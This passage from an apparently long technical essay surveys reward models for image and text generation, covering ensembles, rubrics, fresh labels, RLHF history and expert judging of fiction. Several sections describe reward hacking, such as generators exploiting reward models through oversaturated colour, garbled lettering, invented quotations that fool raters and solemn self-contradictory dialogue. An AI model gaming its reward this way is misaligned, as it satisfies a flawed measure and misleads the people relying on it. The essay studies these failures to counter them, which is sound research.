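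Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. The predicted rating cannot show this, so people have to judge the outputs during training. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 57% one with reasonable confidence takes about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint. Five checkpoints would need 11,000 comparisons, which would cost between $440 and $4,200 at the earlier estimates of 4 to 38 cents each. Most serious projects can afford this, and it is much safer than trusting a machine judge that may share the reward model's errors.

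**Ensembles.** Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they don't share. If each of $m$ models has error variance $\tau^2$ and any two have correlation $c$, the average has an error variance of

$$\tau^2\left(c + \frac{1 - c}{m}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and averaging any number of models can reduce it by at most half. Models built on similar backbones and trained on similar votes are likely to have strongly correlated errors.

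Combining rewards with different purposes should help more, but it can still fail badly. Zheng and colleagues raised several scores at once on a weaker generator using the recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore, object checks and lettering checks. When Ban and colleagues tried that recipe on FLUX.2-dev, the trained version won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original according to Gemini, and 39.6% according to GPT-5.4.

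**Rubrics and detectors** have the best recent results for images because they can target exactly what a preference model misses, but somebody has to notice the failure first. Ban and colleagues found garbled text and photographic drift by examining the generator's losses, and a generator trained against those two exploits may learn a third. Each checklist also has its own errors that a generator can exploit, as the wooden horse showed, so people still have to check the images.

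**Fresh labels.** Labelling the current generator's outputs goes further, because it corrects the reward model in the very region where optimisation has exposed its errors. Once raters have rejected enough oversaturated pictures, saturation stops paying. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The gain becomes

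$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The peak of this curve is $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high as with a single round, which explains why online collection is an effective defence. These gains cannot continue indefinitely, and real raters will find later rounds harder to judge. Online collection also does nothing about random errors, which affect $\alpha$. Only more or better labels can reduce those errors.

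Fresh labels also cannot correct an error that the raters share. If raters believe invented quotations, having them rate more answers that contain such quotations trains the reward model to score those answers even higher. The raters need a different way of judging, such as enough time to read the passage, a search tool to find the quotation in it, or thorough tests for a program. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

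## What image generation shares with preference fine-tuning of language models

Learning a reward from comparisons and then optimising it was done in video games and simulated robots before it was applied to text and images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without showing them the score. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned to raise its predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model trained on their choices. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

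People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. On the racing game Enduro, labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked on tasks with no existing score, such as teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

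Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When they collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### From summaries to pictures

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and got summaries that mostly copied from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues kept the same basic method but supervised their labellers much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

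People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-trained model ten times as large 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 65%, even after an adjustment for its longer summaries. Without any training on news articles, this larger model also scored almost as well on news as a model of the same size that had learned from news summaries, and it used about half as many words.

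The summarisation experiment took thousands of hours of labelling and 320 GPU-days of computing. The researchers could not afford an equally expensive set of good human-written summaries for the model to imitate, so the experiment does not show that comparing summaries was the best use of the labellers' time.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, applied preference fine-tuning to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their prompts combined an object with a number, a colour or a background, as in "two green dogs on the table". Labellers marked about 27,000 pictures as good or bad matches for their prompts. They accepted 70% of the pictures for colour prompts but only 34% for number prompts.

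The reward model was a small network on top of CLIP's embeddings. It was also trained to identify each good picture's real prompt among altered ones, such as "blue dog" in place of "red dog". Three years later, Su and colleagues used much the same idea to stop reward models from scoring images on attractiveness alone.

Lee and colleagues returned to imitation to update the generator. They trained it on its own pictures, weighted by predicted reward, and on 625,000 real pictures. They expected reinforcement learning to work better but left it for later because it needs so much tuning.

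Nine raters then compared the new generator with the original on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters thought the new pictures matched the prompt better. At least seven preferred the original's image quality in 15% of comparisons and the new generator's in 10%. Some pictures were oversaturated, repeated an object or varied too little.

The real pictures limited the damage. The original generator scored 14.0 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The score rose to 26.6 after training on the labelled pictures alone, but only to 16.8 after training on the full mixture.

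When the researchers generated 16 pictures per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest predicted rewards, the match to the prompt improved almost as much as it did with training, with no loss of quality. Compared directly with this selection method, the trained generator won more often on matching the prompt (20% to 10%) but lost on quality (3% to 20%). The reward model was therefore good enough to be useful, and the crude update was probably the weaker part.

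The table sets the three projects side by side.

| | Games and robots (2017) | Summaries (2020) | Pictures (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None; the agent responds to its surroundings | A Reddit post | A short description |
| Output | Movements or game moves | Up to 48 tokens | One picture |
| Label | Choice between two clips | Choice between two summaries | Good or bad |
| Reward model | Several networks that score each moment | A language model with a new head | A small network on CLIP embeddings |
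| Anchor | None | KL penalty towards the imitation-trained model | Continued training on real pictures |
| Update | Policy gradient | Policy gradient (PPO) | Imitation weighted by reward |
| Typical failure | Endless rallies in Pong | Summaries that the reward model overrates | Oversaturated colours, repeated objects |

Later image methods added the policy gradients and KL penalties that earlier ones lacked. The overall scheme carries over well, but several differences affect how developers should use it.

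### Probabilities, gradients and computing costs

A language model can calculate the exact probability of a text, but a diffusion model can only approximate the probability of an image. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) applies DPO to both kinds of model, using one reward model to select training pairs for an image generator and for a model that answers questions about images in words. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.1 for the written answers and 5,000 for the images. It multiplies log-probabilities in the first case and denoising errors in the second, so a developer can't reuse a good setting from one in the other.

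Exact probabilities make a language model easier to update, but they don't indicate quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that, between two summaries from their model trained on comparisons, people preferred the more probable one no more than 50% of the time.

The reward's gradient can pass back through pixels but not through sampled words, so developers of text generators have to compare many sampled answers to find out what raised the score.

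Image and text generation also differ in which steps use the most computation. A diffusion model runs its network many times for each picture, while an ordinary reward model runs once. Hu and colleagues report that generating and scoring pictures took about 56% of each training iteration, and note that scoring now takes little computation while generation still takes a lot. With text, the judge can require the most computation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training a writer with 27 billion parameters on the verdicts of a judge with 2.4 trillion. Choosing prompts carefully therefore saves more computation for images, and a smaller judge may save more for text.

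### How long a judgement takes

People can take in a picture at a glance but have to read a text from beginning to end. The times below come from Christiano and colleagues for clips, Zhao and colleagues for paintings, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) for chat, *JudgmentBench* (2026) for legal work, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) for long answers and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) for research reports.

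| Judgement | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Choice between two short clips | 3–5 seconds |
| Experts' choice between two paintings | 21–28 seconds |
| Rating in a chat conversation | 56–57 seconds |
| Lawyers' evaluation of legal work | About 5 minutes |
| Choice between two long answers | 7 minutes |
| Experts' ranking of three research reports | 45–50 minutes |

The raters and tasks differ, so these times show only the rough scale. Prices rise even faster than times because long texts often require experts. Each ranking of the research reports cost about $25 at the experts' average wage of $31 an hour. A seven-minute choice would cost $29 at the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered its experts, compared with the 4 to 38 cents estimated earlier for a quick judgement. Experts may also have to look up facts that they can't verify by careful reading alone.

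Some images also need expert judges, because a layout can look attractive and still fail as an advertisement. For *TASTE* (2026), professional designers compared AI-generated graphic designs.

Once someone has read a long text, it makes sense to ask them for more than which version they prefer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds instead of 419, or 9% longer. Each comparison then produced about ten training pairs instead of one, mostly through machine rewrites of the disliked passages. Because these pairs come from a single reading, they are worth less than ten independent judgements.

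### Checkable answers and taste

Many text tasks no longer need human ratings. *StoryAlign* (2026) points out that training on automatic checks produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. Stories, however, have no correct answer to check.

A reward model's skill at judging correctness doesn't carry over to judging taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models whose accuracy on a benchmark of mostly factual tasks ranged from 59% to 84%. On everyday questions of preference, all seven scored between 60% and 69%. Part of this limit on accuracy comes from the task itself, because people disagree on such questions.

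Some properties of images can also be checked automatically. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) combines two learned preference models with automatic checks of lettering and objects. The important distinction in both media is therefore whether a task has a correct answer to check against. The number of tigers in a picture can be checked like the answer to a mathematics problem, but the quality of a painting or a short story mostly can't.

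### Creative writing judged by experts

Fiction is a good test of this claim. If the problems seen with pictures arise because there is no correct answer to check against, the same problems should appear when language models write stories.

Reward models struggle to judge fiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a benchmark of pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the same standards, then scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. Ordinary reward models agreed with the evaluators' preferences 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while reward models that wrote out their reasoning agreed 81.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for pictures in the Z-Reward experiment, although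 neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

A modest number of expert edits can help train a reward model. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs that a language model had written and professional writers had improved. Each edit implies a comparison, because the edited version should be better than the original. This kind of label suits text better than images, because few raters could repaint a malformed hand. The best model was 74% accurate on a collection of 4,729 judgements of writing, on which the general-purpose language models tested did little better than chance. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time on new texts.

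Stories show the same over-optimisation as pictures. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert, so the experiment tests ways to save expert labels rather than to match human taste. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 stories and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100. When the small model judged its own stories, the expert's score rose briefly and then fell, and training recovered only 8% of the 39-point gain.

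Ye and Benton then taught the small judge to reproduce the expert's written critiques and scores, adding fresh examples as the writer changed. This recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. A judge trained on the scores alone was easier to exploit. The saving may be smaller with people, who need time to explain their scores. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, collecting raters' reasons took about five times as long as collecting their judgements. At that rate, 20 times fewer judgements would save only about two thirds of the experts' time. The extra time should matter less for stories, where reading takes up more of the total.

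Oversaturated colour in generated images has equivalents in generated writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists exploits that appeared while a model trained on creative writing, including dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, garbled fragments in the middle of sentences, and whole imaginary societies that exist only to illustrate one lesson about feelings. Like oversaturated colour, solemn dialogue may impress a judge who doesn't look closely.

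Whether raters are experts or general readers can matter more for prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and graduates of leading writing programmes write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The readers were 28 people with the same kind of training as the graduates and 516 college-educated members of the public, and none knew which excerpts were AI-written. The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

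| How the AI learned the style | AI excerpt chosen for quality by experts | AI excerpt chosen for quality by general readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and a few examples | 27% | 57% |
| From fine-tuning on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

For text from prompted models, a reward model trained on general readers' preferences would have favoured the text that experts rejected. General readers also hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the experts), so one reader's label would have been a poor predictor of another's choice. Disagreement between groups may matter less for pictures. In *PrefGen* (2025), crowd workers and experts favoured the same image generator, although the paper suggests that crowd workers rely more on colour and first impressions. The study compared only a few generators, so it is weak evidence about pictures in general.

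The fine-tuning that won over the experts used no ratings. It trained the model to imitate books that editors, critics and prize juries had already selected. The limits of imitation matter much less when the examples are excellent. The contest also favoured imitation because the human writers had to adopt somebody else's style.

*Aligning Autoresearch* uses existing books and articles by experts in place of new labels. A program searches for rubrics that score expert text as far above the generator's text as possible, and the generator then trains to satisfy them. The rubrics improved story continuations and academic and encyclopaedic writing, but the researchers warn that they don't yet fully capture expert quality and may be biased towards their own model.

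### One reward model for text and images

If preferences for text and images have much in common, labels for one should help a reward model judge the other. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Omni-Reward* by training the same base model on different sets of labels. Raters could declare a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on text | Accuracy on pictures |
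|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.3% | 45.4% |
| Pictures and video only | 52.3% | 58.9% |
| All types | 75.3% | 58.4% |

The base model scored 61.4% on text and 47.4% on pictures. Text labels therefore didn't help the model judge pictures, and picture labels made it worse at judging text. Training on all the labels preserved both skills but hardly improved either, so the model seems to have learned the two skills separately within one network.

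Wang and colleagues report more encouraging results for pictures and written answers about pictures. Labels on written answers raised a model's accuracy on generated pictures from 53.2% to 61.8%, close to the 64.0% it reached with picture labels. Joint training, which also included video, raised it to 70.9%. To test whether longer training explained the gain, Wang and colleagues trained the picture-only model for as many steps as the joint one, and it reached only 65.0%. But the extra steps repeated the same labels, and Gao and colleagues found that repeating labels adds little while new ones help. The joint model's gain could therefore have come from mixing tasks or from more varied data.

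The two projects' results also conflict. In *Omni-Reward*, training on labels for written answers about images lowered accuracy on generated pictures to 41.5%. The base models, labels and tests all differed, so it is unclear which result is more typical. A developer who needs to judge pictures should still collect labels on pictures, even though joint reward models are convenient.

### One generator for text and images

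Some recent models generate text and images with the same network, so one reward can be used to optimise both. *UniGRPO* (2026) describes a model that reasons in words about a prompt before generating the image. Each action is either a token or a denoising step, and the only reward comes after the last step. Training on the finished image's score can therefore also improve the model's written reasoning.

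Even when one network generates both text and images, the updates usually remain separate for each medium, because choosing a word and removing noise are mathematically different. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) applies GRPO to the text and DiffusionNFT to the images, although both updates use the outcome of the whole sequence. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) extends the reward-weighted imitation that Lee and colleagues used, with the usual likelihood loss for text and squared error for images.

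A shared generator can also change what makes a picture good. In *CLEAR* (2026), a model answers questions about degraded photographs and may generate a picture as part of its reasoning. The reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, so the picture needs no human rating. An ugly picture can still receive the full reward if it helps the model read a blurred sign, for example.
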